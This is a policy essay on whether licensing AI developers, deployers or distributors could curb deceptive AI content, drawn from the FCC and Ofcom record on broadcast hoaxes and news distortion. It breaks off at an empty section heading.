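# Licensing distributors to control deceptive AI content: what the broadcasting record shows

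## What a broadcasting license is, and how it could apply to AI

A broadcasting license is a government's permission to run a radio or television station, usually for a fixed term and always on conditions. Broadcasting without one is illegal. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues the licenses. The President appoints its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. In Britain, the regulator is Ofcom, the Office of Communications. Both agencies enforce rules against misleading audiences, and both can fine a station or take away its license for airing a hoax or a faked news report. A government could require a similar license for companies that offer AI products or carry what those products generate. Whether it should depends on how well broadcast licensing worked and how closely an AI company resembles a radio station.

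### Why governments license broadcasters

Radio licensing did not originally let the government choose who could broadcast. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, a 1912 act made it a misdemeanor to transmit without a license from the secretary of commerce, but Congress had written the act for wireless telegraphy. Commercial voice broadcasting took off after station KDKA in Pittsburgh aired the election results of November 1920. The secretary tried to prevent interference between the new stations by setting frequencies, power limits and hours in their licenses. But a 1923 ruling obliged him to license anyone who met the statutory requirements, and in 1926 a federal court in Illinois held that he could not add conditions of his own. Stations then ignored his limits and drowned one another out.

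Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission that could refuse license applications. It could grant licenses for up to three years, and it had to consider whether granting each one would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The FCC replaced the commission under the Communications Act of 1934 and kept the test.

The government originally licensed broadcasters to prevent interference, and deception had little to do with it. Two stations cannot share a frequency in one place, so the government picks one and excludes the others. This is the root of the scarcity rationale, the legal argument that government may regulate broadcasters more than newspapers because usable frequencies are few. In a public notice, the FCC (2026) described the arrangement as a bargain in which a station gets free and exclusive use of a valuable public resource and must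 serve its community in exchange. According to the notice, the government raised $19.8 billion when it auctioned part of the television band for wireless broadband, and $10.05 billion of that went to the winning broadcast bidders. An AI company's license would come with no such resource, only permission to keep doing what the company already does.

### Terms, renewal and objections

An applicant for a new station in the United States first gets a construction permit, usually for three years, and then a license once the station is finished. The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks, according to its manual for viewers and listeners, *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019). ABC or Fox therefore needs a license only for the stations it owns. The agency generally does not regulate the internet.

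Under the U.S. Code, a broadcasting license lasts at most eight years. The limit was three years until 1981, when Congress raised it to five for television and seven for radio. In 1996, Congress raised it to eight for both. With each extension, stations had to apply for renewal less often.

Renewal is nearly automatic for a station with a clean record. The U.S. Code's *Application for license* requires the FCC to renew a license if, over the past term, the station served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and had no smaller violations that together amount to a "pattern of abuse". If the station falls short, the FCC can renew for a shorter term or attach conditions. It can refuse renewal only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and only if no mitigating factor justifies a lesser penalty. It may not consider whether a rival would do a better job. The existing license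 stays in force during hearings and appeals.

All of this favors the station that already holds the license, so refusals are rare. Stuart Benjamin, a telecommunications scholar, said in Duke Law School's *Why the FCC is reviving the news distortion rule* (2025) that over 25 years the FCC had revoked a license, or denied a renewal or transfer, only a handful of times. Those cases involved egregious violations of objective standards, such as a licensee lying to the FCC about a fraud conviction.

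Members of the public can object when a station's license comes up for renewal. Stations must announce on air that their license is about to expire. A "party in interest" may then file a petition to deny, which must allege specific facts, supported by a sworn statement from someone with first-hand knowledge of them. If the petition raises a "substantial and material question of fact", the FCC must hold a hearing. Anyone can instead send an informal objection, often just a letter, at any time before the decision. A complaint through the FCC's consumer website does not count as a petition or an informal objection.

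In 2023, for instance, the Media and Democracy Project, an advocacy group, petitioned against renewing the license of Fox 29 in Philadelphia. Alfred Sikes, a Republican who chaired the FCC from 1989 to 1993, filed in support of the petition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted his view that Fox was now "in the promotion business". His complaint was about Fox as a whole, but the petition had to target a local station because the station holds the license.

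One common type of British television license has no renewal date. Ofcom's guide for holders, *Television Licensable Content Service (TLCS)* (2020), explains that the license runs until the holder surrenders it or Ofcom, the regulator, revokes it. Ofcom can refuse an application only on grounds listed in law. One of these, under *Licensing of television licensable content services*, is that the applicant is not a "fit and proper" person, and Ofcom can revoke the license later if it is no longer satisfied on that point. Holders must keep recordings of everything they air for 60 days and hand them over on request, so Ofcom can check what was broadcast. The explanatory notes to the *Communications Act 2003* (2003) put the maximum fine for a breach at £250,000 or 5 percent of qualifying revenue, whichever is greater. *Ofcom weighs up sanction for GB News* (Tobitt, 2024) lists Ofcom's other options,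 which range from ordering a correction to shortening, suspending or revoking the license.

### The public interest standard and the ban on censorship

To get and keep its license, a US station must meet the public interest standard. Benjamin called this standard "unusually broad" and added that such a power would be unconstitutional over any form of communication except broadcasting. The networks challenged the standard in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), after the FCC announced that it would refuse licenses to stations with certain kinds of network contract. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the standard was not too vague to be lawful, and that refusing a license on this ground did not deny anyone freedom of speech.

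But Section 326 of the same Communications Act, titled *Censorship* in the U.S. Code, denies the FCC any "power of censorship" over what stations transmit. It also bars any regulation or license condition that would "interfere with the right of free speech by means of radio communication".

The two are hard to reconcile. A station serves the public mostly through its programs, so a regulator judging that service ends up looking at the programs. A regulator who can withhold a license because of a station's programs can influence them without banning any.

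The FCC's description of its authority over content has varied with its leadership, although the statute has not changed. In its 2019 manual, the agency called its role in overseeing content "very limited" and said it could not prevent the broadcast of any point of view. In its May 2026 notice, issued a month after it ordered ABC to file early for renewal of its stations' licenses, the agency stressed a 1983 appeals court ruling that the power to license in the public interest includes the power to license on the basis of programming. It cited Section 326 without discussing it, alongside a remark that the agency's authority "has its limits". The same day, Commissioner Anna Gomez objected that the public interest "does not mean this administration's interests", according to TV Technology's *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations*.

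On paper, the FCC has limited itself to two narrow rules against falsehood. The broadcast hoax rule of 1992 forbids knowingly airing a false report of a crime or catastrophe if the report causes substantial public harm. The news distortion policy, which the agency has never added to its regulations, forbids deliberately falsifying or slanting the news.

### How a license gives a regulator leverage

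A prank call shows the mechanism better than either rule. On August 23, 2007, WSKQ-FM, a Spanish-language station in New York, twice aired a call in which a performer posed as a hospital doctor. He told a woman that her husband had been in a motorcycle accident and needed blood, then that her husband had died. She was crying by the time the performer told her it was a joke.

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2010) proposed a $16,000 forfeiture, or fine, because nobody had told a woman before a prank call that a station would record and broadcast her. The amount was four times the base penalty. Her husband had asked for the call, and the performer was a contractor hired by the station's parent company to supply prank calls. The FCC proceeded only against WSKQ Licensing, Inc., the company that held the station's license. The company argued that the contractor had made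 the call, but the FCC answered that licensees are responsible for both employees and contractors. It also warned that further violations could lead to proceedings to revoke the license.

Not knowing what happened does not excuse a station either. Broadcast Law Blog (2008) described a case in which a caller complained that a station had aired a call without consent. The employee had already left, and the station could not confirm that the call had taken place, but the FCC found the caller's evidence convincing and held the station responsible.

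The WSKQ fine was weak by itself. The station had aired a very similar call 35 days earlier, for which the FCC fined it another $16,000, but the agency did not act on that call until 2008, too late to discourage the second one. The final order on the August call came nearly five years after the broadcast, according to Adweek's *Spanish Station WSKQ Slapped with $16,000 Fine for Prank Call in 2007*. The sentence about revocation, rather than the fine, could make a station manager careful. Licensing leverage is the influence a regulator has over a company because it can refuse, shorten, condition or withdraw the company's license. Where it works, the threat makes the manager think harder about whom to put on air, and the regulator never has to carry it out. The case also shows how indirectly a license can bear on deception, since the FCC fined WSKQ for breaking a rule that protects the privacy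 of people on the telephone, not for lying.

### Licenses, registration and ordinary law

Registration requires operators to tell the government that they are operating, but not to get its approval first. The radio license of 1912 in effect became a registration once the courts ruled that the secretary of commerce could not turn anyone away, so he knew who was on the air but could do very little to control them.

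Unlike a licensing system, an ordinary law enforced by fines forbids some conduct to everyone and punishes offenders afterwards, and an offender who pays the fine stays in business. Citizens band radio, the short-range radio associated with truckers, comes close to this model. Since 1982, Congress has let the FCC allow people to use it without individual licenses, though they must still obey the rules.

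The BBC is a larger example. It broadcasts under a royal charter and holds no license, but *Procedures for the consideration of statutory sanctions in breaches of broadcast licences* (2011) still made it subject to Ofcom's sanctions. Ofcom used that power in December 2025. It can embarrass or fine the BBC, but it cannot punish it by withholding a license.

AI proposals do not always use these terms carefully. A scheme is a registration, whatever it is called, if the regulator can neither refuse a company permission to start nor stop it later. A true license is the strongest of these instruments, and the extra power matters most against a company that would willingly pay a fine and carry on.

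### Deceptive content and the AI chain

Deceptive content is content that someone makes or presents so that people take something false as true. Fabricated audio or video passed off as real is the obvious case, but content can be deceptive without being fabricated. In its *Decision* (2025), Ofcom found a BBC documentary materially misleading because it failed to disclose information about its narrator and his family background. A synthetic recording of a politician's voice is not deceptive if a satirist plainly labels it as synthetic. A chatbot's ordinary factual mistake is not deceptive either, because nobody set out to pass off a falsehood.

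In radio, one company hires the performer, decides what to air and runs the transmitter. In AI, several companies divide those jobs. A developer trains the model, as OpenAI does with the GPT models. A deployer offers a model to users as a product, as Microsoft does with its Copilot assistant, built on OpenAI's models. A distributor carries the resulting content to an audience, as YouTube does with video. One company can fill more than one role. Google trains the Gemini models, offers them in its own app and owns YouTube.

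Suppose somebody repeats the WSKQ prank with these tools. He has an AI assistant write the script and a voice generator read it in the voice of a real doctor, then posts the recording on a video platform. None of the companies hired him, and possibly none of them knows his name. The developer never saw the script, and the platform had no part in producing the audio. The designer of an AI license has to decide which company is responsible, a question the FCC never faced because only one company held a license.

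### The four conditions

The FCC's hold over a station like WSKQ rests on four conditions, and radio happens to satisfy all of them fairly well.

- Unlicensed operation can be stopped. An illegal transmitter gives away its position whenever it is on the air, and running one has been a crime since 1912.
- Licensees are few and identifiable. The United States had 660 commercial radio stations at the end of 1938. There are far more today, but each must still identify itself on air every hour.
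- The license is worth more than the deception. A prank call brings in some listeners for a morning, while losing the license closes the station.
- The licensee controls what goes out. WSKQ had the call on tape and could have declined to play it.

Legal liability does not require the last condition, since a court can make a company pay for something it could not prevent. In 1934 a federal judge in Missouri allowed a defamation suit against a station over a remark in a CBS program it was relaying from New York, although the words came too fast for anyone at the station to cut them off. The threat of losing a license, however, changes what goes out only if the company can stop it.

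None of the four conditions is met automatically with AI, and a design that secures one may make another harder to meet. Licensing the largest platforms would cover a short list of well-known companies, but those companies did not make the content and see it only once a user uploads it. Licensing deployers would cover parties more closely involved in making the content, but there are many more of them. Every choice in the design, from what the license forbids to how it treats people who operate without one, needs testing against all four conditions.

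## How licensing dealt with hoax broadcasts

The most famous hoax in American radio was Orson Welles's production of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on October 30, 1938. Welles staged the play as if it were live news of a Martian invasion. *“Jitterbugs” and “Crack-pots”* (Potter, 2003) recounts how a special bulletin interrupted a dance orchestra with word of explosions on Mars. The New York Times' *Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact* (1938) described "a wave of mass hysteria" among thousands of listeners, with traffic jams and swamped police switchboards.

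Many historians now think that newspapers exaggerated the panic. Dawes (2019) notes that its extent and the number of people affected remain in dispute. Letters about the broadcast were more favorable than the headlines. According to the website Brewminate, 91 percent of the letters to Welles's theater company were positive, and roughly 40 percent of the letters to the FCC supported the broadcast. The FCC letters are better evidence of public reaction, because admirers were the most likely to write to the theater company.

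After Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, the FCC opened an investigation and Congress demanded a law. Welles and others apologized, the network promised to prevent a repeat, and the FCC closed its investigation, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *Orson Welles’ War of the Worlds Turns 85*. The FCC imposed no penalty, and Congress passed no law. Levine (2000) argues in *A History and Analysis of the Federal Communications Commission’s Response* that the FCC has struggled ever since to prevent harmful hoaxes without discouraging imaginative radio.

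### The station that lost its license

KIKX, a station in Tucson, Arizona, lost its license over a hoax. On Saturday, January 19, 1974, its newscasts falsely reported that one of its disc jockeys had been kidnapped. He was taking a few days off to move his family, and the station had planned a contest around his disappearance. Listeners called the police, who told the station to "knock it off". The contest ran until the following Wednesday morning, the day after the general manager learned that the FCC would investigate.

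An administrative judge ruled against renewing KIKX's license in 1976. The FCC upheld the decision in 1980, a federal appeals court upheld it in 1982, and the station went off the air that July, more than eight years after the four-day hoax. The hoax was the main ground for denying renewal, though the FCC had other complaints about the station.

Two commissioners thought the punishment excessive. Jones (1980), in *Dissenting Statement*, argued that the FCC should ask whether it could trust the owner in future. The owner had been out of town and did not usually hear about promotions costing less than $500. His general manager had mentioned a problem involving the police but gave no details. Once the owner learned what had happened, he ended the contest, apologized on air and tightened his control over promotions. The majority took a harsher view. The FCC later recalled that the station had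 refused a police request to stop and had broadcast a rebuttal when a local television station exposed the hoax.

Both sides were judging how well the owner supervised his staff. Neither claimed that he had thought up the hoax.

### Four letters and a fine

Hoaxes continued after the KIKX case. Between 1989 and 1992, the FCC punished five more stations. Four received a letter of admonition, a formal reprimand that the agency can consider when the station applies for renewal or its owner wants to sell.

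The FCC admonished KSLX-FM in October 1989 for falsely reporting that someone had taken the station hostage. In July 1990, it sent a letter to WCCC, in Connecticut, which had falsely reported a nearby volcanic eruption. *Amendment of Part 73 Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1992), the FCC order that created the hoax rule, lists both among the hoaxes that alarmed the public and needlessly diverted police or other emergency services.

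The most damaging of the five hoaxes aired on KROQ-FM in the Los Angeles area on June 13, 1990. The morning hosts, Kevin Ryder and Gene "Bean" Baxter, ran a segment called "Confess Your Crime", and an anonymous caller said he had murdered his girlfriend. The caller was actually a friend of the hosts, an announcer at an Arizona station whom KROQ hired shortly afterwards. The sheriff's department investigated the confession for ten months. The television program "Unsolved Mysteries" ran the call twice and received about 400 responses linking it to real crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will KROQ Get Away With 'Murder'?* (1991). Lis Cummings, whose 19-year-old daughter had been shot dead the year before, told the newspaper that the tape had given her hope of finding the killer.

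The hosts hid the truth from their managers until April 1991, when law enforcement officials passed on incriminating information. KROQ then suspended them without pay for about eleven days, apologized on air, and arranged for them to do community service and repay the sheriff. The Los Angeles Times' *Rocking the Listener's Trust* put the amount offered to the sheriff at $12,170.98. KROQ also agreed to pay for an educational pamphlet on false broadcasts for stations across the country. In *Inquiry into Broadcast of Hoax Murder Confession over Station KROQ-FM* (1991), the FCC accepted that management had known nothing and had acted promptly. It admonished the station anyway, because licensees are responsible for their employees' conduct, and put the matter on KROQ's permanent record.

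KSHE in St. Louis was the only one of the five to pay a fine. On January 29, 1991, two weeks into the Persian Gulf War, disc jockey John Ulett announced that the United States was under nuclear attack, over a tone like the one used for emergency broadcasts. The FCC said the stunt could have caused widespread panic and fined the station $25,000, then the maximum for a single violation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *RADIO* (1991), KSHE said Ulett had acted without management's knowledge, and it suspended him for a week.

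WALE, an AM station in Providence, Rhode Island, falsely reported that one of its hosts had been shot in the head. Police rushed to the scene. Managers disciplined those responsible and promptly took remedial steps, but the FCC still admonished the station in 1992.

The penalties depended on which law a station had broken, not on how much harm it caused. A fake confession that took up ten months of detective work led to a letter, while a mock attack that caused no reported injuries led to the maximum fine. Congress had authorized the FCC to fine broadcasters for violating a rule, regulation or order, but no rule covered hoaxes. The FCC could fine KSHE because the station had broken a separate statutory ban on false distress signals. The other four had broken only a general duty to serve the public interest, so the FCC could admonish them or try to take their licenses, but it had no penalty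 in between. It had dropped its one specific policy on scare announcements in 1985, calling it "regulatory overkill".

### The 1992 rule

The FCC's *Amendment of Part 73 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1991) proposed a rule that would let the agency impose fines for hoaxes. James Quello, who had joined the dissent in the KIKX case, welcomed the proposal but warned that it must not prevent programs like "War of the Worlds". The FCC adopted the rule in May 1992. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Broadcast hoaxes* (2024) differs from the adopted rule only in layout.

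A station violates the hoax rule only if it knowingly airs a false report of a crime or catastrophe, could foresee that the report would cause substantial public harm, and directly causes such harm. Each of these conditions leaves some deceptive broadcasts outside the rule.

The 1991 draft covered any material that a station knew to be false, but the final version covers only crimes and catastrophes. It defines a crime as any act that the law punishes criminally, and a catastrophe as an actual or imminent disaster involving a "violent or sudden event affecting the public". A station can therefore announce a fake trade of a football star, which the FCC gave as an example of a prank it did not want to regulate.

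The rule applies only if the licensee knew of the hoax, but the FCC counts employees' knowledge as the licensee's. Otherwise the rule would be almost useless, since the people on air at both KROQ and KSHE acted without management's knowledge. The FCC reasoned that holding stations accountable would push them to warn their staff about the rule and monitor their conduct. A station that corrects a hoax afterwards has still violated the rule, but the correction can reduce the penalty, sometimes to nothing.

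This part of the rule would work poorly for AI, because the person who knows that a recording is false is usually a user, not an employee. If a legislator copied the hoax rule into an AI license word for word, most companies could truthfully say that none of their employees knew the recording was false.

Harm is foreseeable if the station could expect it "with a significant degree of certainty". The FCC presumes that the public will behave rationally, so stations are not responsible for bizarre reactions. The believability of the broadcast matters most. The FCC's examples of unbelievable broadcasts included an earlier report that amoebas were invading a city and an imagined one about a giant gorilla climbing the Empire State Building. Airing a hoax on April Fools' Day is a weaker defense, because the date does not make a very realistic hoax harmless.

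The broadcast must also cause actual harm, beginning while it is on air or shortly afterward. The harm must be damage to property, damage to public health or safety, or the diversion of police and other emergency services. A few questions to the police or complaints to the station are not enough. In its 1991 proposal, the FCC had asked whether a grossly irresponsible station should escape punishment because its broadcast happened to cause no harm. Under the final rule it does, since "the mere threat of harm is not sufficient". KSHE's mock attack might not have violated the rule.

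The requirement of public harm would also exclude many AI deceptions. WSKQ's prank call, though cruel, frightened one person. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to persuade a grandmother to wire money also harms one person at a time. A license aimed at such fraud would need a different definition of harm.

If a station clearly labels a program as fiction, in a way that is reasonable in the circumstances, the FCC presumes that any harm was unforeseeable. As examples of reasonable practice, it suggested disclaimers at the beginning and end, and at least every 15 minutes during the program. The 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast opened with an announcement that it was a play, but listeners who tuned in late did not hear this until about 40 minutes into the hour. An FCC fact sheet later overstated the rule by telling the public that "this type of broadcast is against the law". A violation also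 requires proof of knowledge, foreseeability and actual harm.

Two broadcasts abroad show that a notice at the start of a hoax may not be enough. In December 2006, RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, interrupted its schedule to report that Flanders had declared independence. The report opened with a caption saying that this was perhaps not fiction. RTBF added a plain caption saying that it was fiction about half an hour later, after the responsible minister intervened. In March 2010, the Georgian channel Imedi reported that Russian forces were invading and that the president was dead. It introduced the report as a simulation but did not label it as one while it ran, and frightened people overloaded the phone networks. Under the FCC's guidance, neither station could have counted on the protection for disclaimers. The minister's intervention in Belgium brought a quick correction,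 but it also involved a politician in editorial decisions.

### What broadcasters objected to

CBS, NBC, National Public Radio, the National Association of Broadcasters and a communications law firm all opposed the rule. They first argued that it was unnecessary because harmful hoaxes were rare and stations already had good reasons to avoid them: an admonition could hurt a station at license renewal, hoaxers faced criminal charges and lawsuits, and stations that fooled their listeners would lose them. CBS warned the FCC not to underestimate the effect of a letter of admonition.

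The FCC did not dispute that hoaxes were rare, but it said that the serious ones endangered the public and that a fine would deter more than a letter and be less drastic than revocation. A law firm had suggested a policy instead of a rule, but a policy would have left the agency with only letters and revocation.

The broadcasters also feared that vague terms such as "public harm" would make stations timid, especially about drama. CBS and National Public Radio had said they would be more comfortable with a rule confined to crimes and catastrophes, and the FCC adopted one. It did not grant the full exemption for dramatizations that CBS, National Public Radio and NBC wanted, but it added the protection for disclaimers. It declined to set a numerical threshold for substantial harm and left that to the facts of each case.

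The FCC argued that the rule satisfied the First Amendment because it covered only known falsehoods that foreseeably caused real harm. It cited a California case in which a radio contest encouraged listeners to race to announced locations and a motorist died. The state's highest court upheld a verdict against the station in 1975.

### Use of the rule since 1992

By the end of 2020, the FCC had rarely considered a possible violation of the rule and had never found a station in violation (Timmer, 2020, *News Reporting on Trump's COVID-19 Treatments*).

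On April 1, 1992, weeks before the FCC adopted its hoax rule, two hosts at WNOR in Virginia told listeners that Mount Trashmore, a park built on a landfill, was about to explode. The FCC admonished the station's owners but could not fine them under the later rule, according to KGW. The hosts lost two weeks' pay, and one recalled thinking that their radio career was over.

In March 2020, the advocacy group Free Press (2020) asked the FCC to apply its hoax rule to news coverage of the pandemic. President Trump had promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, and stations had carried his remarks live. Free Press argued that stations were airing dangerous falsehoods without context. It cited an Arizona man who died after swallowing a similar-sounding chemical and whose wife was hospitalized. It wanted the FCC to investigate and to issue guidance recommending that stations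 disclose when something they aired was "false or scientifically suspect".

Within two weeks, the FCC refused Free Press's request for an inquiry. In *Free Press Emergency Petition for Inquiry Into Broadcast of False Information* (2020), FCC staff said that airing a president's statements during a fast-moving crisis did not amount to knowingly broadcasting falsehoods. They also said that stations could not have foreseen that people would drink fish tank cleaner after hearing remarks about a drug that doctors would administer. They added that the hoax rule did not cover opinions and that even a recommended disclaimer would be "government coercion by another name". Free Press replied that the agency had mischaracterized its petition.

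Timmer agreed with the result, though he thought some parts of the case were closer than the letter implied. A pandemic might count as a catastrophe, or it might not, because it is neither violent nor sudden. Trump's later musing about injecting disinfectant would have given Free Press a stronger case than the drug claims, since medical authorities uniformly warned against it and a station could hardly have been unaware of the danger. But punishing stations could have made them cover the pandemic less, and Timmer preferred to leave the correction to other speakers. He also pointed out in Just Security's *Broadcasters and Trump's False Information on Coronavirus* (2020) that the rule does not cover websites or cable channels such as CNN and Fox News, so enforcement would have reached only some of the false information.

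The 2020 petition concerned stations that had passed on what someone else said, whereas at KROQ and WALE someone at the station invented the story. The FCC was unwilling to treat the two as the same offense. Platforms that carry AI-generated content are more like the 2020 stations than like KROQ.

### Whether hoaxes became rarer, and why

The rule may have gone unused because stations stopped airing dangerous hoaxes, or because it is too narrow to cover them. Timmer's account fits the first explanation better. If hoaxes had continued but fallen outside the rule, the FCC would probably have dismissed many complaints, but Timmer found very few cases of any kind. This inference is not strong, because some victims may not have complained. Hoaxes were also uncommon before 1992, so their number could not have fallen much.

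It is harder to credit the rule itself. Before the FCC ruled on KROQ, the Los Angeles Times asked people in the radio business what would deter a repeat. Jeff Wyatt, program director at a rival station, said that nobody would care about a letter of reprimand, but that a $20,000 fine would send a message. Bill Richards, program director at another rival, thought the publicity would be worth it "even if it costs the station hundreds of thousands of dollars". The FCC announced KSHE's $25,000 fine that week. Less than a year later, after the FCC had proposed the hoax rule, WNOR broadcast its Mount Trashmore hoax. Either its two hosts had not heard about the kind of fine Wyatt thought would work, or it did not deter them.

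The threat of an angry audience seems to be an even weaker deterrent. Ryder and Baxter's show ranked 18th in its market when the confession came to light, and the scandal made them famous. "They couldn't have bought press like this," Wyatt said. NBC told the FCC that hoaxes damage a station's credibility, and over years that may be true.

Lawsuits probably discourage hoaxes more than the FCC's hoax rule does. A station cannot know in advance what a jury will award, and the rule's requirement of immediate public harm does not limit private claims. David Oxenford, a lawyer who represents broadcasters, reminds stations every spring to be careful with April Fools' pranks. In *With April Fools Day Almost Upon Us* (2026), he warned that even a case the station wins can be expensive to defend and bring bad publicity. Large fines for misusing emergency alert tones, under separate rules, also discourage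 the most frightening kind of hoax.

Employers can directly discipline the person on air. A Boston television station fired the producer responsible for a fake volcano report in 1980, and he called the decision "fully justified", according to The Canton Citizen's *True Tales from Canton’s Past*. Suspensions of a week or two were more common and do not seem to have deterred many hosts. But managers had a reason to supervise live shows more closely, because they could not use their own ignorance as an excuse. KIKX's owner tightened his control over promotions only after the FCC began to investigate.

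The license probably worked by making station owners answer for their staff, whom they could train, suspend or fire. The 1992 rule added a penalty for failure, but owners were already responsible before then, and the cases are not enough to separate the rule's effect from that of lawsuits. An AI license would have to work differently, because a company that offers a voice generator does not employ its users. It can close a user's account, but the user can open another under a different name or switch to a competitor's tool.

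## Whether license rules deterred distorted news

Unlike the hoax rule, the FCC's news distortion policy covers all news, including political reporting, but violations are much harder to prove.

The FCC's policy against distorted news dates from its 1949 report on editorials by broadcasters. The FCC reasoned that stations' duty to operate in the public interest barred them from using their control over programs to "distort or suppress the basic factual information" on which public debate depends. The same report established the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. According to *Petition for Special Relief* (Barrett, Chong and colleagues, 2025), the distortion policy lay largely dormant until the late 1960s, when several stations and networks were accused of staging or falsifying news. The FCC repealed the fairness doctrine in 1987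 but kept the distortion policy, which had taken its modern form by then. The petitioners, eleven former FCC officials including seven commissioners or chairs, want the agency to repeal the distortion policy.

### The four tests

*Hunger in America*, a 1968 CBS documentary, did most to shape the modern policy. It opened with a baby in a San Antonio hospital who, it said, was dying of starvation. The death certificate listed causes related to premature birth. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest* recounts that the FCC held up the renewal of CBS's station licenses while it investigated. In 1969 the FCC decided to take no further action. The mistake appeared to come from conversations between the film crew and hospital staff, and the FCC was concerned with deliberate slanting of the news rather than sloppy journalism.

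That test of deliberate distortion is the first of four. Error or carelessness alone is not a violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025), a complaint fails even if it shows that the station should have known a report was false.

A complainant also needs "extrinsic evidence", meaning evidence from outside the broadcast, such as written or oral instructions from station managers, outtakes (footage the station recorded but did not use) or proof of bribery. This requirement keeps the FCC from watching a program and deciding for itself whether it was true.

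The distortion must concern a significant event, not a minor or incidental part of the report. In a 1985 case, a federal appeals court agreed with the FCC that "60 Minutes" had not distorted the news by staging an investigator's interrogation of a woman over a fraudulent insurance claim. She had taken part in the fraud and confessed, so the report was basically accurate.

Finally, the evidence must implicate the station's owners, top management or news management. The FCC said in 1969 that if reporters staged a story on their own, it would normally refer the matter to the station and the license would not be at risk. A manager's ignorance therefore protects the station, though it is no excuse under the hoax rule. The FCC tried to limit this protection by requiring licensees to have a policy of honesty for their news staff and to take reasonable precautions. According to the National Association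 of Broadcasters (2025), a station can also be liable if its managers abdicated their responsibility.

The FCC gave up some of its leverage in the same decision. It had just delayed CBS's license renewals over a complaint, and it said it would not do so again without outside evidence of deliberate distortion involving management. A regulator can delay a renewal without proving anything, which makes delays easy to abuse. The threat of delay was also one of the few parts of the policy that a station owner might have feared.

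### Eight findings in fifty years

Raphael (2001), in *The FCC's broadcast news distortion rules*, made the first quantitative analysis of the FCC's distortion decisions, covering 1969 to 1999, and concluded that the policy was "largely symbolic". Strict evidence requirements, a heavy burden of proof, a shifting definition of news and sometimes arbitrary reasoning made it hard for complainants to succeed.

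Five of Raphael's cases involved both distortion and some action against a license. In two, the FCC gave the stations short-term renewals, which Raphael called a form of probation, and later renewed their licenses normally. Both stations had committed numerous other infractions. In the other three, broadcasters lost their licenses for many violations, including distortion.

People now cite a total of eight cases in which the FCC found stations liable for distorting news. Barrett and colleagues give that figure for 1969 to 2019, with only one case after 1985, and draw on Raphael and a 2019 article by Joel Timmer. TechFreedom's *Response to FCC Chair Brendan Carr* (2026) repeats the figure for the same fifty years but cites only Raphael, whose data stop in 1999.

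The counts of five and eight are consistent if all eight findings fall within Raphael's thirty years and Timmer's extension to 2019 added none. Stuart Benjamin's account supports this. He told Duke Law School that the FCC had applied the policy only once since 1982 and not at all in more than thirty years. Five of the eight findings, then, affected a license, and the other three had milder outcomes. The petition's summary describes the eight findings as spanning "60 years", but the period it gives is fifty.

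Seven of the eight therefore came before 1982, or about one every two years, followed by one in the next 38.

The figure also depends on what counts as news distortion. Barrett and colleagues say the cases typically involved staged or invented events, such as the fake kidnapping at KIKX in Tucson. The count cannot include all four stations that the FCC admonished for hoaxes between 1989 and 1992, because it has at most one finding after 1985. KIKX appears in the records of both policies, so its lost license counts only once as evidence about deterrence.

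### Star Stations and the truck fire

The case that comes closest to punishing biased news is Star Stations, decided in 1975. The company's owner, Burden, held licenses for several radio stations and used their newscasts to help politicians he favored. In 1964 he wanted Senator Hartke to receive frequent, favorable mentions. In 1966 he announced that he meant to get Mark Hatfield, the governor of Oregon, into the U.S. Senate. His staff were to carry only positive items about Hatfield and only negative ones about his opponent, Representative Duncan. The FCC found that over one period Hatfield got nearly twice as many stories as Duncan. It called the newscasts "a deception of the public" and refused to renew Burden's licenses. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision in *Star Broadcasting Inc. v. F. C. C* (1975).

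The case easily meets all four tests. The owner gave the orders himself, staff could testify to them, and the subject was a Senate election.

*Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check*, by Daniel Suhr, uses the Burden case to rebut the claim that the FCC has never penalized a station for its news coverage. Suhr is president of the Center for American Rights, a law firm that has filed distortion complaints against network stations. He points out that Burden's stations never reported anything untrue and says that "the intentional slant to a favored candidate did him in". He adds two cases that Raphael did not count. In 1949, the FCC was reviewing the license of KMPC, whose owner had ordered news slanted against people he disliked. The matter lapsed when the owner died. In 1985, an FCC board criticized a licensee, also a Democratic state senator, who had falsely said on live television that a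 Republican candidate for governor had bounced a check.

Robert Corn-Revere, a First Amendment litigator who was once chief counsel to the FCC's James Quello, answered him in *Fact Checking Without Facts*. He says the Star Stations record filled more than thirty volumes. The charges included cheating advertisers with manipulated ratings, lying to the FCC, intimidating witnesses, making illegal campaign contributions, bribing local officials and trying to bribe a U.S. senator to end the company's trouble with the FCC. The 1985 case, he adds, was a contest between applicants for a new FM station, so no license was at risk of revocation.

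Corn-Revere's argument is stronger. The FCC could have refused Burden's renewals for the bribery and the lies alone, and no case shows that it would have refused them for the slanted news alone. Suhr is right that the FCC treated the slanting as a serious offense in itself, and that the record is not empty. But by his own account, several of the five license cases dealt with weather or sports reporting and two concerned hoaxes, and he considers only Star Stations on point. An owner who read these decisions in 1980 would have learned not to bribe officials or lie to the FCC, but much less about what happens to an otherwise law-abiding station that favors a candidate.

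The one later finding came in 1993, when the FCC sent NBC a letter over a report on a truck with a supposedly unsafe gas tank. The program's makers had staged a fire by attaching incendiary devices to the tank. Benjamin, who called the standards "a paper tiger", told Duke Law School that the letter had no effect on renewal and that such mild actions have been the norm. The FCC's 1992 hoax rule allowed fines, but the agency made no matching change for distorted news.

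### How *Serafyn* loosened the evidence test

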